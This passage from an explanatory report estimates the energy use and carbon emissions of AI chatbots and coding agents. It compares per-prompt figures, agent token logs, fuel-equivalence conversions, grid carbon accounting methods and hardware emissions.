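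The multiplier can't correct for batching. Multiplying AI Energy Score's 1.72 Wh by 1.7 gives 2.9 Wh for a Llama answer, but multiplying ML.ENERGY's 0.28 Wh by 1.7 gives 0.48 Wh. Finding out how busy the chips were during the test is more important than choosing between a multiplier of 1.7 and one of 2.

### Altman's 0.34 Wh

Altman gave his figure in a June 2025 blog post, in a passage quoted by Willison. He compared the average query's energy use to running an oven for a little over a second, but didn't define "average" or say what OpenAI counted. Oviedo and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the company measured or estimated the number. In Science News, Luccioni objected that a rigorous answer would have to be a range.

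Google's data give a rough idea of how much the boundary could change the 0.34 Wh figure for ChatGPT. If the figure already includes everything Google counts, it needs no correction. If it covers only the chips, the full figure would be about 0.58 Wh. If it also came from OpenAI's most efficient sites, the full figure would be about 0.82 Wh. This uncertainty makes little difference to a comparison with a car journey, but it means nobody can say whether ChatGPT or Gemini uses less energy per answer.

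| Source | Method | What it counts | How busy the chips are | Energy per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Vries, 2023 | Hardware specifications | Servers | No batching | About 3 Wh |
| Epoch AI | Hardware specifications | Server and building | About 10% of top speed | 0.3 Wh |
| Oviedo and colleagues | Specifications and published speed tests | Server and building | Full batches | 0.31 Wh |
| AI Energy Score, Llama 3.1 70B | Bench measurement | Chips | One request at a time | 1.72 Wh |
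| ML.ENERGY, Llama 3.1 70B | Bench measurement | Chips | Batches | 0.28 Wh, later 0.04 Wh |
| Altman | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 0.34 Wh |
| Elsworth and colleagues, narrow | Metered in service | Chips | Best 10% of sites | 0.10 Wh |
| Elsworth and colleagues, full | Metered in service | Server, idle machines and building | All sites | 0.24 Wh |

The Llama rows are for a smaller model than the one Oviedo and colleagues describe, so the table illustrates the methods but can't be used to rank the models.

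### What companies had not published by late 2026

No other major chatbot company has published its own measurement since Google did. Earth911's *Your AI Carbon Footprint* lists OpenAI and Google as the only companies with a figure per query. It found none from Anthropic, xAI, Apple or Perplexity, or from Microsoft for Copilot. Garland and Heneghan, writing in November 2026, still relied on the 2025 figures from Altman, Google and the Microsoft researchers. Google's 2026 environmental report gives the same 33-fold fall in energy per prompt, according to The Heart of Tech's *Google’s Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*.

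Mistral AI's study covers more of the life cycle than Google's, but Hugging Face's *What kind of environmental impacts are AI companies disclosing?* criticises it for not giving energy use per prompt. Without that figure, the study can't be compared with the other two. The same article reports that Mistral has since said, in a paywalled publication, that training caused 95% of Mistral Large 2's lifecycle emissions. If so, inference caused about 1,000 tonnes. At 1.14 g per answer, that is fewer than a billion answers in 18 months.

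California's SB 253 was supposed to produce more data. From November 2026, it requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in revenue to report their Scope 1 and 2 emissions, which come from their own operations and the energy they use. Raimonde and Maxwell (2026), in *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic had published no emissions figures by August. Both companies rent data-centre capacity from others, so they might classify its emissions as Scope 3, the category for supply chains.

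In November 2026, a federal appeals court halted California's plan to require Scope 3 reports from 2027 but let the rest of the law go ahead, as Mirza (2026) reported in *What's next for California's climate laws following an appeals court split decision*. An AI company could therefore comply while leaving out most of the electricity that serves its users. Even a complete report would give emissions for the whole company, and calculating the energy per prompt would also require the number of prompts and what else the machines were doing.

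Outside estimates are improving. In September 2026 the Sustainable AI Group, which Luccioni co-founded, launched CLEER, a method for estimating the energy of models that outsiders can't measure. The group's *CLEER Dashboard* describes more than 2,400 test runs on open models. CLEER estimates a closed model's energy per token from measurements of the open models that perform most like it. It counts the chips, the rest of the server, idle capacity, cooling and power distribution, with a default PUE of 1.45. Google uses a similar boundary, so CLEER's results are easier to compare with Google's 0.24 Wh than most outside estimates are. The matching is the weak point, because a company that uses unusual chips or keeps many machines in reserve could use much more or less energy than the open models suggest.

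## Choose a unit of use that fits the task

Google and OpenAI both report their energy figures per prompt. This unit suits a chatbot, because a short message usually leads to one answer. With an agent, one prompt can start a few seconds or several hours of work.

Couch reports that in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the standing instructions and tool descriptions take up about 20,000 tokens before he types anything. When he asks the agent to familiarise itself with a project, the model responds with requests to list a folder and search for files. His laptop runs those commands and sends back the results, along with the instructions, the tool descriptions and the whole conversation so far. This repeats until the model has enough information to write a summary. One typed sentence can cause 5 or 10 calls to the model, all of them far longer than a chat message.

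The text sent to the model with each call, called the context, grows as the work continues. Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026) studied ten weeks of one engineer's Claude Code use in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*. The model re-read an average of 70,000 tokens per call in the first tenth of a session and 372,000 in the last tenth. The same short prompt can therefore use several times as much energy late in a session as at the start.

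### Eight weeks of one person's use

Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at the payments company Stripe, reported his own use of Claude Code in *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, August 2026). Claude Code stores a log on the user's computer with exact token counts for every call, so he only had to estimate the energy per token. Between 31 May and 25 July he typed 1,138 prompts, which led to just over 14,000 calls that processed 3.2 billion tokens, or about 2.8 million per prompt. A simple chat exchange uses around a thousand tokens.

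His best estimate is that this took 170 kWh of data-centre electricity, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh:

170,000 Wh ÷ 1,138 prompts = about 150 Wh per prompt

150 Wh ÷ 0.24 Wh for Google's median chat prompt = about 600

One prompt uses 60 to 290 Wh, or 250 to 1,200 times the chat figure. He averaged 3.0 kWh a day, but on his heaviest day, when several agents worked in parallel on a large geographic analysis, he used about 11 kWh. That is more than a third of what an average US home uses in a day.

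Anyone repeating this could miscount the tokens. Claude Code writes each call's token counts on several lines of the log, so adding up every line would have inflated Hausfather's total 2.2 times. The analysis code, which Claude wrote for him, doubled his token count because the computer had stored the files twice. He noticed only because the numbers seemed too high. Vartziotis and colleagues found an undercount. When an agent hands part of a job to a helper agent, the main log records only the helper's last call, which understated the helpers' tokens tenfold. Correcting this raised their energy estimate by only about 5%, because the helpers did a small part of the work and mostly ran on a small model.

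### Why cached tokens matter so much

The model's visible output made up only about 0.4% of Hausfather's tokens. About 96% were cached tokens, which are context that the model had already processed in an earlier call.

When a model first processes a token, it computes a set of numbers that represent that token. The server can cache those numbers and load them for the next call instead of computing them again. But the model still has to use the stored numbers for the whole context each time it generates a new token. A cached token therefore takes less energy than a fresh one, but still takes some, and the amount depends on the length of the context and the number of tokens generated.

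No AI company has published the energy use of a cached token. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached tokens, so Hausfather assumed that they also use a tenth of the energy, with 1% and 25% as his lower and upper bounds. Almost all of his range comes from this assumption. The table applies a published factor of 0.32 Wh per 1,000 fresh input tokens, and a PUE of 1.1, to his 3.07 billion cached tokens. Subtracting the results from his totals leaves about 60 kWh for everything else.

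| Energy of a cached token, compared with a fresh one | Cached tokens | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 kWh | 60 kWh | 71 kWh |
| 10% | 108 kWh | 60 kWh | 168 kWh |
| 25% | 270 kWh | 60 kWh | 330 kWh |

### Three ways to convert tokens to energy

The 0.32 Wh factor comes from Watershed, a company that makes carbon-accounting software. Bistline, Ulissi and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, derived it from Google's 0.24 Wh per prompt. Google doesn't publish the length of its median prompt, so they assumed about 500 tokens, and that an output token takes three times as much energy as an input token. They then multiplied by PUE to add the building's overhead, which Google's figure already includes, so their result is probably about 10% too high.

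Hausfather also tried Couch's estimates of energy use per token. Couch started from Epoch AI's estimate that a ChatGPT question with about 100,000 tokens of input uses 40 Wh. Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input, so he assumed the same ratio for energy. This gives 390 Wh per million input tokens, 1,950 Wh per million output tokens and, at a tenth of the input rate, 39 Wh per million cached tokens. The third method was claude-carbon, a tool that estimates each model's energy use from its price.

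Hausfather got a result between 70 and 330 kWh with all three methods. Applying Couch's factors to the token shares in the log, for example, gives about 200 kWh. The agreement is less reassuring because all three methods estimate the energy used by cached tokens from Anthropic's price for them, and Couch points out that prices also reflect business strategy. Bistline and colleagues warn that fixed factors per token tend to underestimate the energy used by long contexts and agents.

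Two studies from November 2026 directly examine the energy used by cached tokens. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula from the arithmetic and memory reads that a model performs, and tests it against measurements of 13 models on H100 chips. The formula predicts that, without caching, a typical agent request uses 13 times as much energy as an ordinary one. Caching removes 93% of the energy for reading the input, but the agent request still uses 4.8 times as much as an ordinary one because the model has to look back over a long context.

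Vartziotis and colleagues calculated the energy for their engineer's 0.99 billion tokens, 95% of them cached, in four ways:

| How the method treats cached tokens | Estimated energy |
|---|---|
| EcoLogits, an existing tool that counts only output tokens | 10 kWh |
| Their model, with cached tokens free | 37 kWh |
| Their model, with the cost of looking back at cached tokens | 248 kWh |
| Their model, with cached tokens costing as much as fresh ones | 456 kWh |

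They prefer the 248 kWh estimate, though they say it is towards the high end of what is plausible. They had checked their model only on requests with 500 input tokens, while a typical call in the log had over 150,000. In that typical call, the cached tokens took about 28% of the energy needed to process them afresh, above Hausfather's upper limit.

Scaled to Hausfather's 3.2 billion tokens, the 248 kWh estimate would be about 800 kWh, and the low end of that estimate's range (105 kWh) would be about 340 kWh. The EcoLogits figure would be about 30 kWh, but it leaves out the context, which is hard to justify when context makes up nearly all the tokens. Hausfather's 170 kWh is a reasonable central estimate, but the true figure could well be above 330 kWh.

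A check that Couch reports also gives no sign that his factors are too high. His usage consumes about 75 Wh per dollar at Anthropic's prices. At that rate, revenue of $10 billion a year would imply about 85 MW of inference. Anthropic had more than 1 GW of data-centre capacity, and about 40% of its computing spending in 2025 went to inference. The same share of capacity would be roughly 400 MW. Idle chips, free users and discounted subscriptions probably explain much of the gap.

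### Comparing the logs

In January 2026, Couch estimated that his median Claude Code session used 41 Wh. It had 24 calls, 5 from messages he typed and 19 from tool results, and processed about 592,000 tokens. Hausfather's median session used around 600 Wh, with over a hundred calls and about ten million tokens.

| | Couch, median session | Hausfather, average over the log | Vartziotis and colleagues, average over the log |
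|---|---|---|---|
| Calls per typed prompt | 5 | 12 | 4 |
| Tokens per call | 25,000 | 230,000 | 270,000 |
| Energy per typed prompt | 8 Wh | 150 Wh | 250 Wh |
| Energy per million tokens | 69 Wh | 53 Wh | 250 Wh |

Hausfather's energy figure per prompt is 18 times Couch's, but his figure per million tokens is slightly lower, so almost all of the difference comes from how much work each man gave his agents. The engineer made fewer calls per prompt than Hausfather, and the engineer's energy per prompt is higher only because of the method used to convert tokens to energy.

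These logs are good evidence of how coding agents work. Three people with different jobs all made several calls per prompt, and in the two logs that include the share of cached tokens, it was about 95%. This follows from the way the software resends the conversation, so it should hold for other Claude Code users too. But the logs contain no energy measurements, and we can't infer an average user's habits from them. People who publish an analysis of their AI use tend to be enthusiasts, and Hausfather says he probably uses far more than most people. Multiplying his 170 kWh by the number of people who use coding agents would greatly overestimate their total energy use. The logs also don't show what the work replaced or whether it was worth doing.

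Energy use differs even more between kinds of task. Hausfather reads a chart of published estimates by Bistline and colleagues as running from thousandths of a watt-hour for categorizing a piece of text to 50 to 500 Wh for an agent task with 5 to 50 model calls, a difference of more than 100,000 times. The white paper's summary gives a more cautious figure of more than 100 times. The top of the range has the weakest support, because the researchers scaled it up from a chatbot figure instead of measuring agents. Judging by the logs, it seems about right for coding agents, since Couch's median session is just below it and Hausfather's is just above.

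### A year of heavy use

If the eight weeks were typical, Hausfather would use about 1.1 MWh a year (0.4 to 2.2 MWh), or a tenth of an average US household's electricity. At the US average of 341 g per kWh, that emits about 370 kg of CO2 equivalent, with a range of 150 to 730 kg. He compares this with other yearly activities:

| Activity | His AI use as a share of its emissions |
|---|---|
| Driving a typical US petrol car 11,500 miles | 8% |
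| Driving an electric car 11,500 miles in California | About half |
| One economy round trip from San Francisco to New York | About half |
| Everything the average American does in a year | 2% |

At 400 g a mile, 370 kg is about 925 miles in a petrol car, or roughly a month of driving.

The electric car looks better than it should here because Hausfather charges it on California's cleaner grid but runs the AI on the US average. The car would use about 3,450 kWh, three times as much electricity as the AI, so on the same grid his AI use would emit about a third as much as the car. The flight figure counts only CO2. He notes that contrails and other effects would add at least 50%, which would also put the AI's emissions at about a third of the flight's.

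His total leaves out training. If developing the models takes as much energy as running them, which is a reasonable central assumption for a leading company, his total for the year rises to about 740 kg of CO2, roughly the same as the flight.

### Median and mean

The 600-fold ratio compares a mean with a median. Hausfather divided his total by the number of prompts, which gives a mean, while Google's 0.24 Wh is for a median prompt. A few very heavy prompts raise a mean a lot but barely change a median.

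Elsworth and colleagues chose the median for Google's figure because they found that small groups of prompts, either very long or sent to models with little traffic, used a disproportionate amount of energy, and that these outliers changed a lot over time. Their 0.24 Wh is the average energy per prompt for the model that answers the middle prompt.

An invented example shows what this hides. Suppose that model A answers 30% of prompts at 0.1 Wh each, model B answers 50% at 0.24 Wh and model C answers 20% at 3 Wh. The middle prompt goes to model B, so the median is 0.24 Wh. The mean is three times as high:

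(0.3 × 0.1) + (0.5 × 0.24) + (0.2 × 3) = 0.75 Wh

A billion prompts would use 0.75 GWh, but multiplying the median by a billion gives only 0.24 GWh. If each request to model C used ten times as much energy, the mean would rise to about 6 Wh and the median would stay at 0.24 Wh. The error therefore grows as more people use reasoning models and agents.

A simulation by Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft gives a more realistic example. They estimate a median of 0.31 Wh per query. Multiplying that by a billion queries gives 0.31 GWh, but their own total is 0.73 GWh. Part of the gap comes from the 1.31 factor they apply to a whole fleet. Without it, the mean is about 0.56 Wh per query, or 1.8 times the median. If one query in ten is long, with around 5,000 tokens of output instead of 300, the total rises to 1.7 GWh, and the long queries use about 60% of it.

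According to Microsoft's June 2026 summary of the study, a typical query uses 0.16 to 0.60 Wh. This range covers the middle half of the simulated results, so a quarter of the queries use more. The mean is close to the top of the range.

This affects Innes's estimate that ChatGPT uses 600 MWh a day, because it relies on Google's median. Multiplying the estimate by the ratio in the simulation with long queries (1.7 ÷ 0.31) gives about 3.3 GWh a day, or 1.2 TWh a year. That is still less than 1% of the electricity used by AI-focused data centres. Hausfather's ratio also changes, because his 150 Wh is only about 270 times a mean chat query of 0.56 Wh.

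Fast Company Middle East's *How much energy does agentic AI actually use?* introduced a much bigger mistake. It reported that Hausfather's "median prompt" used around 150 kilowatt-hours, when the figure was a mean of 150 watt-hours. At 150 kWh per prompt, his eight weeks of use would have taken 171 MWh, enough for 16 US homes for a year. The article also says that this is 600 times a chatbot query, but 600 times 0.24 Wh is only 144 Wh.

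### Which unit to use

Energy per prompt suits ordinary chat, where one message leads to one answer. The median is better for showing what a normal question uses, and the mean is right for calculating a total. For an agent, a figure per prompt means little without the number of calls and tokens it covers.

Energy per token suits a company that already has usage logs. Bistline and colleagues recommend reporting emissions per million tokens, partly because businesses already track tokens to control their costs. Fresh input, cached input and output need separate figures, since a single average would be badly wrong for an agent that mostly re-reads its context. Energy per token is a poor way to compare models, because companies split text into tokens differently, and a model that gives longer answers can look efficient per token even if it uses more energy to give the same answer.

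Energy per finished task is the best unit for comparing two ways of doing the same job, such as two agents, or an agent and a person. It has to include the failed attempts. Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues (2026), in *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents*, gave an agent 30 tasks and made one tool fail late in each. They measured the chip board's energy above idle when the agent carried on from the failure and when it went back and repeated the interrupted step:

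| | Carry on | Repeat the step |
|---|---|---|
| Average energy per attempt | 1,208 J | 1,295 J |
| Tasks finished correctly | 24 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Energy per correct task | 1,510 J | 1,439 J |

Carrying on used less energy per attempt but more per correct result. The comparison covers only three tasks, so a larger test could change the ranking, but energy per correct result is the right measure. Calculating it requires a reliable way to tell whether a task succeeded. Software tests can often do this for code, but Bistline and colleagues note that AI output in general has no auditable measure of quality.

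Energy per user-year is the natural unit for comparisons with a car, a home or a yearly flight. It avoids having to define a prompt or a task, but it needs a description of the user. Someone who sends ChatGPT about 1,000 prompts a year, at 0.34 Wh each, uses about 0.34 kWh, while Hausfather uses about 1,100 kWh, over 3,000 times as much.

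## Convert electricity and fuel to a common measure

AI use is usually measured in kWh of electricity, and driving in gallons of petrol. Many comparisons only convert the petrol to kWh, which treats a kWh of heat in fuel as equivalent to a kWh of electricity. But most power plants that burn fuel use two or three kWh of it to make one kWh of electricity.

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), a different body from the IEA, publishes heat rates, which are the amounts of fuel energy that plants use to generate one kWh. It gives them in British thermal units (Btu). A kWh contains 3,412 Btu, so dividing 3,412 by the heat rate gives a plant's efficiency, as EIA's *What is the efficiency of different types of power plants?* explains. The 2024 averages for US plants come from EIA's *Average Tested Heat Rates by Prime Mover and Energy Source*:

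| Type of plant | Heat rate (Btu per kWh) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Gas, combined cycle (the turbine's exhaust heat also makes steam) | 7,548 | 45% |
| Coal, steam | 10,018 | 34% |
| Nuclear | 10,443 | 33% |
| Gas, simple turbine | 10,999 | 31% |

A petrol car loses even more. Only 12% to 30% of the energy in its fuel moves the car, according to the US government guide *Where the Energy Goes*, and the engine loses most of the rest as heat.

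Comparing electric and petrol cars by kWh alone overstates the electric car's advantage because it ignores the heat lost at the power plant. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *Greenhouse Gas Equivalencies Calculator* uses averages of 22.8 miles per gallon for petrol cars and light trucks and 3.6 miles per kWh for electric cars. A gallon of petrol holds about 33.7 kWh, so the petrol vehicle uses 1.48 kWh a mile and the electric one 0.28 kWh, a fivefold gap. The gap in CO2 is less than fourfold, at 393 g a mile for the petrol vehicle and 104 g for the electric one on the average US grid. The "miles per gallon equivalent" on American car labels also ignores the lost heat, since it matches electricity to petrol by energy content alone, as EPA's *Text Version of the Electric Vehicle Label* explains.

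### The tanker calculation

The claim that training a model takes a tanker truck of fuel can be checked with the usual figures for GPT-3's final run, 1,287 MWh and 552 tonnes. Suppose the tanker carries 9,000 gallons of petrol:

9,000 gallons × 33.7 kWh = 303 MWh

9,000 gallons × 8.887 kg = 80 tonnes of CO2

There are three reasonable ways to compare the run with the tanker:

By energy content: 1,287 MWh ÷ 303 MWh = 4.2 tankers

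By carbon: 552 t ÷ 80 t = 6.9 tankers

By fuel burnt at a 40%-efficient power plant: (1,287 MWh ÷ 0.40) ÷ 303 MWh = 10.6 tankers

A writer could therefore equate the same training run to 4, 7 or 11 tankers of petrol. The lowest number is the least useful, because a computer can't run on petrol without a generator, and a generator would need about 11 tankers to produce that electricity. The carbon figure, 7, is the right one for a claim about climate. It is lower than 11 because some of the grid's electricity comes from nuclear, hydro, wind and solar plants, which burn no fuel, and because natural gas emits over a quarter less CO2 than petrol for the same heat.

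Official sources support these constants, with small differences. The 8.887 kg of CO2 per gallon is the EPA's figure. InsideEVs, a car news site, gives the EPA's energy conversion as 33.705 kWh per gallon. EIA's *Energy conversion calculators* use 120,166 Btu per gallon, or 35.2 kWh, which raises the tanker's energy to 317 MWh. Most of the difference probably comes from how heat content is defined. The EIA uses gross heat content (*British Thermal Unit Conversion Factors*, 2024), which includes heat that could be recovered by condensing the water vapour in the exhaust. The lower figure appears to leave that heat out. Using 317 MWh gives 4.1 tankers by energy content and 10.2 by fuel burnt, so the choice barely matters.

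The 40% efficiency matters more. It is a round number between the averages for combined-cycle gas plants and simple gas turbines. Using the EIA's fuel figure, generating GPT-3's electricity would take 9 tankers of fuel at a combined-cycle plant and 13 at a simple turbine.

Tanker sizes also vary. The EPA's typical tanker holds 8,500 gallons of gasoline, which emits 75.5 tonnes of CO2 when burned, so GPT-3's emissions equal those from 7.3 tankers. Morrison and colleagues probably used that tanker size when they equated 493 tonnes from the OLMo models with 6.5 tankers.

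The same method works for Grok 4, using Epoch AI's estimates of 310 GWh and about 150,000 tonnes:

| Tankers of 9,000 gallons | GPT-3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| By energy content | 4 | 1,000 |
| By carbon | 7 | 1,900 |
| By fuel burnt at 40% efficiency | 11 | 2,600 |

A single tanker is too low for GPT-3 on every measure. It comes closer for BLOOM, whose final run used 690 MWh, or 2.3 tankers by energy content, but emitted only about 39 tonnes on France's mostly nuclear grid, or half a tanker by carbon. Measured in tankers, the carbon figure is higher than the energy figure for GPT-3 and lower for BLOOM, so no fixed factor converts one into the other.

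The USENIX comparison of GPT-4's training with 80 transatlantic flights also compared energy content. A power plant with 40% efficiency would burn 107,500 MWh of fuel to generate the 43,000 MWh of electricity, about as much as 200 flights burn.

A tanker also sounds like more fuel than it is, because each one refuels hundreds of cars. The EPA's average petrol vehicle travels 10,917 miles a year and burns about 479 gallons, or 9 a week. A 9,000-gallon load would therefore fuel nearly 1,000 cars for a week, or 19 for a year. At the EPA's average of 4.29 tonnes of emissions per vehicle per year, GPT-3's 552 tonnes equals the annual emissions of 129 cars, and Grok 4's 150,000 tonnes equals those of about 35,000.

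### From electricity to carbon

Carbon emissions are the best common measure for most comparisons between AI and driving or flying. They reflect both the energy lost when power plants burn fuel and the share of electricity generated without burning fuel. Burning a gallon of petrol always releases about the same amount of CO2, but the emissions from a unit of electricity depend on where the data centre is and which power plants the calculation includes.

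The EPA divides the United States into grid regions. In 2022, upstate New York's grid emitted 125 g of CO2 per kWh, the lowest of any region, and the national average was 373 g. The highest on the mainland was 671 g, in part of the upper Midwest. Generating GPT-3's 1,287 MWh would have emitted 160 tonnes in upstate New York, or 2 tankers, and 864 tonnes in that part of the upper Midwest, or 11 tankers. The choice of region matters even more than the choice between energy content and fuel burnt.

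The differences are larger across the world. *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (Llopis-Garcia, 2026) found that the footprint of using a model varies ninefold between regions. It also cites measurements in which moving a training job to another region changed its emissions by a factor of up to 3.7, while running it at a different hour changed them by at most 8%. Using data for the right region therefore matters much more than using hourly figures instead of an annual average.

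Power line losses make a smaller difference. The EPA's calculator raises the US average from 373 to 394 g per kWh because about 5% of electricity is lost on the way to the customer. This adjustment is reasonable for a household, but a large data centre with its own high-voltage connection probably loses less.

Some company accountants skip kWh and multiply their company's AI spending by the computing industry's average emissions per unit of spending. Llopis-Garcia calculates that this gives 1.7 to 12.3 times the emissions of a physical estimate for the same purchase. The spending method also can't show the effect of moving to a cleaner grid, since the bill might not change.

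### Clean power that a company buys

Location-based accounting counts only the grids that supply a company's sites, while market-based accounting also counts the clean power the company has bought. These purchases usually come with certificates that each entitle their owner to claim a certain amount of clean generation.

Elsworth and colleagues give both figures for Google in 2024, 345 g per kWh location-based and 94 g market-based. Applied to the median Gemini prompt, they give:

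0.24 Wh × 345 g per kWh = 0.083 g

0.24 Wh × 94 g per kWh = 0.023 g

Google's published 0.03 g per prompt includes the lower figure plus about 0.010 g, mainly from making the hardware. That is why the total implies 125 g per kWh, which is higher than Google's market-based figure for electricity alone.

One mile in an average petrol car emits the same amount as the electricity for 4,700 prompts by the location-based method, or 17,400 by the market-based one. The choice of method changes the ratio by a factor of 3.7, far more than the difference between Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt and Altman's of 0.34 Wh.

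The gap between the methods has since grown. The accounting firm Ernst & Young reviewed the 2025 figures of Google's parent company, Alphabet, in its *Independent Accountants' Review Report*. Alphabet's electricity and other purchased energy emitted 15.1 million tonnes by the location-based method and 2.8 million by the market-based one. Alphabet used 44 TWh of energy, so that is roughly 344 and 64 g per kWh. If a Gemini prompt still used 0.24 Wh, its market-based emissions would have fallen from 0.023 to about 0.015 g of CO2, although the grids supplying Google's data centres were about as carbon-intensive as before.

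The company-wide average also masks regional differences in clean power. In North America, the market-based method cuts Alphabet's emissions from 11.7 to 0.8 million tonnes. In Asia and the Pacific, it cuts them only from 2.2 to 1.9 million. That region accounts for 15% of the company's location-based emissions but two-thirds of its market-based ones. The figure of 64 g per kWh may therefore not apply to prompts processed in an Asian data centre.

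News reports on the same year's emissions can seem to conflict. ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals "Getting Harder"* reports that emissions from Google's own operations and purchased energy fell by 2% while its electricity use rose by 37%. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports record emissions. The 2% figure is calculated with market-based accounting and leaves out suppliers, whose emissions rose by 25%, according to the trade site PPC Land.

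The best argument for counting purchased clean power is that a company can pay for wind and solar farms that nobody would otherwise build. The location-based method ignores these purchases, so a company that buys no clean power looks the same as one that buys a lot. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) says the company contracted more than 12 GW of new clean energy in 2025, more than in the previous two years combined. That total includes agreements for energy storage and certificates, and some projects may generate less than planned or never be finished.

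The main argument against this is that buying clean power doesn't change which plants supply a data centre. If a company matches its use to its purchases over a year, solar power from a summer afternoon can offset electricity that a gas plant generated on a winter night. Some of the wind and solar farms would also have been built without the contract, so their certificates change only who can claim the power.

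Two customers can also claim the same clean electricity. To prevent this, accountants need a residual mix, which is what remains of a grid's supply after removing the clean power that buyers have claimed. According to Ernst & Young's report, complete residual-mix figures exist only for Europe, so double counting is possible elsewhere. That includes North America, where most of Alphabet's reduction comes from.

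Stricter rules could fix much of this. In *GreenPassport*, Lu (2026) proposes that a provider should call an AI request "green" only if it can document when the computing ran, show that the clean power could reach the site, and rule out double counting. In 2025, Google began using certificates tied to the time of generation, according to the sustainability news site Trellis. These certificates address the timing problem but can't show that buying them caused a wind farm to be built.

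The location-based figure is better for comparing AI with driving or flying. The EPA's electric-car figures use the grid average, so a market-based figure for a prompt would credit the AI company's clean-power purchases but not a driver's. If drivers' purchases were credited too, the comparison would depend mostly on who had signed which contract. The market-based figure is still worth giving beside the location-based one, because it reflects the electricity the company has bought.

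### Average and marginal power

A grid's average carbon intensity covers all its power plants, while its marginal carbon intensity covers only the plants that respond to changes in demand. When someone uses an extra kWh, the power tends to come from gas or coal, because nuclear plants usually run as much as they can and wind and solar farms generate whatever the weather allows.

The EPA puts the US marginal emissions rate at 637 g per kWh, 1.7 times the average. The ratio can be much higher on clean grids. In upstate New York the average is 125 g and the marginal rate is 417 g, so moving a data centre there may cut emissions by much less than you would estimate from the average.

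Users of the EPA's online calculator can pick the wrong rate by accident. It applies the average rate to electricity "used" and the marginal rate to electricity "avoided", because energy-saving programmes mostly displace fossil-fuel plants. With power-line losses included, GPT-3's 1,287 MWh comes to 507 tonnes of CO2 (6 tankers) if entered as "used" and 865 tonnes (11 tankers) if entered as "avoided".

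The average rate suits a footprint, which divides up emissions that have already happened. The marginal rate suits a decision about whether to use more or less electricity, such as whether to send another prompt or drive another mile in an electric car. Both sides of a comparison need the same kind of rate, because using the marginal rate for AI and the average rate for an electric car would make AI look 1.7 times worse through the mismatch alone.

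Neither rate works well for a new data centre that will draw hundreds of megawatts for years. The EPA's marginal rate describes existing plants that follow demand, but a load that large and steady leads companies to build new plants. A better estimate would be based on what they build, which could be a solar farm with batteries or gas turbines beside the data centre.

### Gas turbines at the data centre

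AI companies have often chosen gas because installing turbines is faster than getting a grid connection. Ostrovsky estimates that nonrenewable sources supply about 65% of data centres' electricity in 2026, up from 60% in 2020, compared with about 57% for the whole US grid. A national average therefore understates the emissions of some new sites, especially those that generate their own power.

The heat rates above make it possible to check Epoch AI's emissions estimate for Grok 4. By the EPA's figures, burning natural gas releases about 52.9 g of CO2 per 1,000 Btu:

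simple turbine: 10,999 Btu × 52.9 g per 1,000 Btu = 582 g per kWh

combined cycle: 7,548 Btu × 52.9 g per 1,000 Btu = 399 g per kWh

Epoch AI used 490 g per kWh, a general figure for natural gas, halfway between these. But xAI relied mainly on mobile turbines, which are normally the simple kind. At 582 g, the run would have emitted about 180,000 tonnes instead of 150,000, which raises the tanker count from 1,900 to about 2,250. Actual emissions could be higher still, because the EIA's averages are for power companies' plants at full load and the calculation leaves out gas that leaks before reaching the turbine. Any electricity that xAI took from the local grid would lower them.

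Applying each figure to the same electricity shows how far the choice can move a result:

| How the electricity is counted | g CO2 per kWh | 0.24 Wh prompt | GPT-3's 1,287 MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, market-based, 2024 | 94 | 0.023 g | 121 t |
| Google, location-based, 2024 | 345 | 0.083 g | 444 t |
| US average, 2022 | 373 | 0.090 g | 480 t |
| Simple gas turbine | 582 | 0.140 g | 749 t |
| US marginal, 2022 | 637 | 0.153 g | 820 t |

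The commonly cited estimate of 552 tonnes of CO2e for training GPT-3 uses an older US grid average of 429 g per kWh. The highest of these figures is nearly seven times the lowest, and each is legitimate for some purpose.

### Emissions from making the hardware

None of those figures includes embodied emissions, the emissions from making the chips and servers. A factory emits them once, so they have to be spread over the machine's working life, much as training energy has to be spread over a model's use:

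hardware emissions per request = (manufacturing emissions ÷ hours of service) × machine-hours per request

Suppose manufacturing a server emits 5,000 kg of CO2 and the server runs for five years, or 43,800 hours. That is 114 g of CO2 for each hour of use. If the server answers 18,000 questions an hour, each question's share is 0.006 g. If the owner replaces the server after three years, the share rises to 0.011 g. If it lasts five years but answers only half as many questions, the share is 0.013 g. A shorter life and more idle time both raise each question's share, even though the manufacturing emissions stay the same.

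Elsworth and colleagues allocate Google's hardware emissions to prompts by the machine time each one uses. They take the emissions for the AI chips, processors and memory from an earlier Google study. The median Gemini prompt in May 2025 comes to 0.010 g, down 36-fold in a year, mainly because each prompt needed less machine time. The figure also includes Google's direct emissions, such as those from backup generators, but these are small. Alphabet's direct emissions in 2025 were 86,100 tonnes, about 1% of its emissions from buying equipment and buildings.

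Hardware therefore accounts for about 30% of the prompt's total emissions (0.010 of 0.033 g, which Google rounds to 0.03). That share is large mainly because the market-based method gives a low figure for electricity emissions. With the location-based method, the total is 0.093 g and hardware accounts for 11%.

Other evidence supports the lower share. Llopis-Garcia reports that Bistline and colleagues assume 17 g of hardware emissions per million tokens. Their energy figures imply that electricity from the average US grid emits about 130 g per million input tokens and 390 g per million output tokens, so hardware accounts for 4% to 12% of the total. The share is much higher on a very clean grid, as it was for BLOOM in France.

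Alphabet's emissions from buying equipment and buildings were about 9 million tonnes in 2025, more than three times its market-based emissions from electricity. That total includes a small amount from the use of products it sold, which the company doesn't report separately. The company accounts differ greatly from the per-prompt figure, partly because they include networking equipment and the construction of data centres and offices, while the per-prompt figure covers only the servers' main components.

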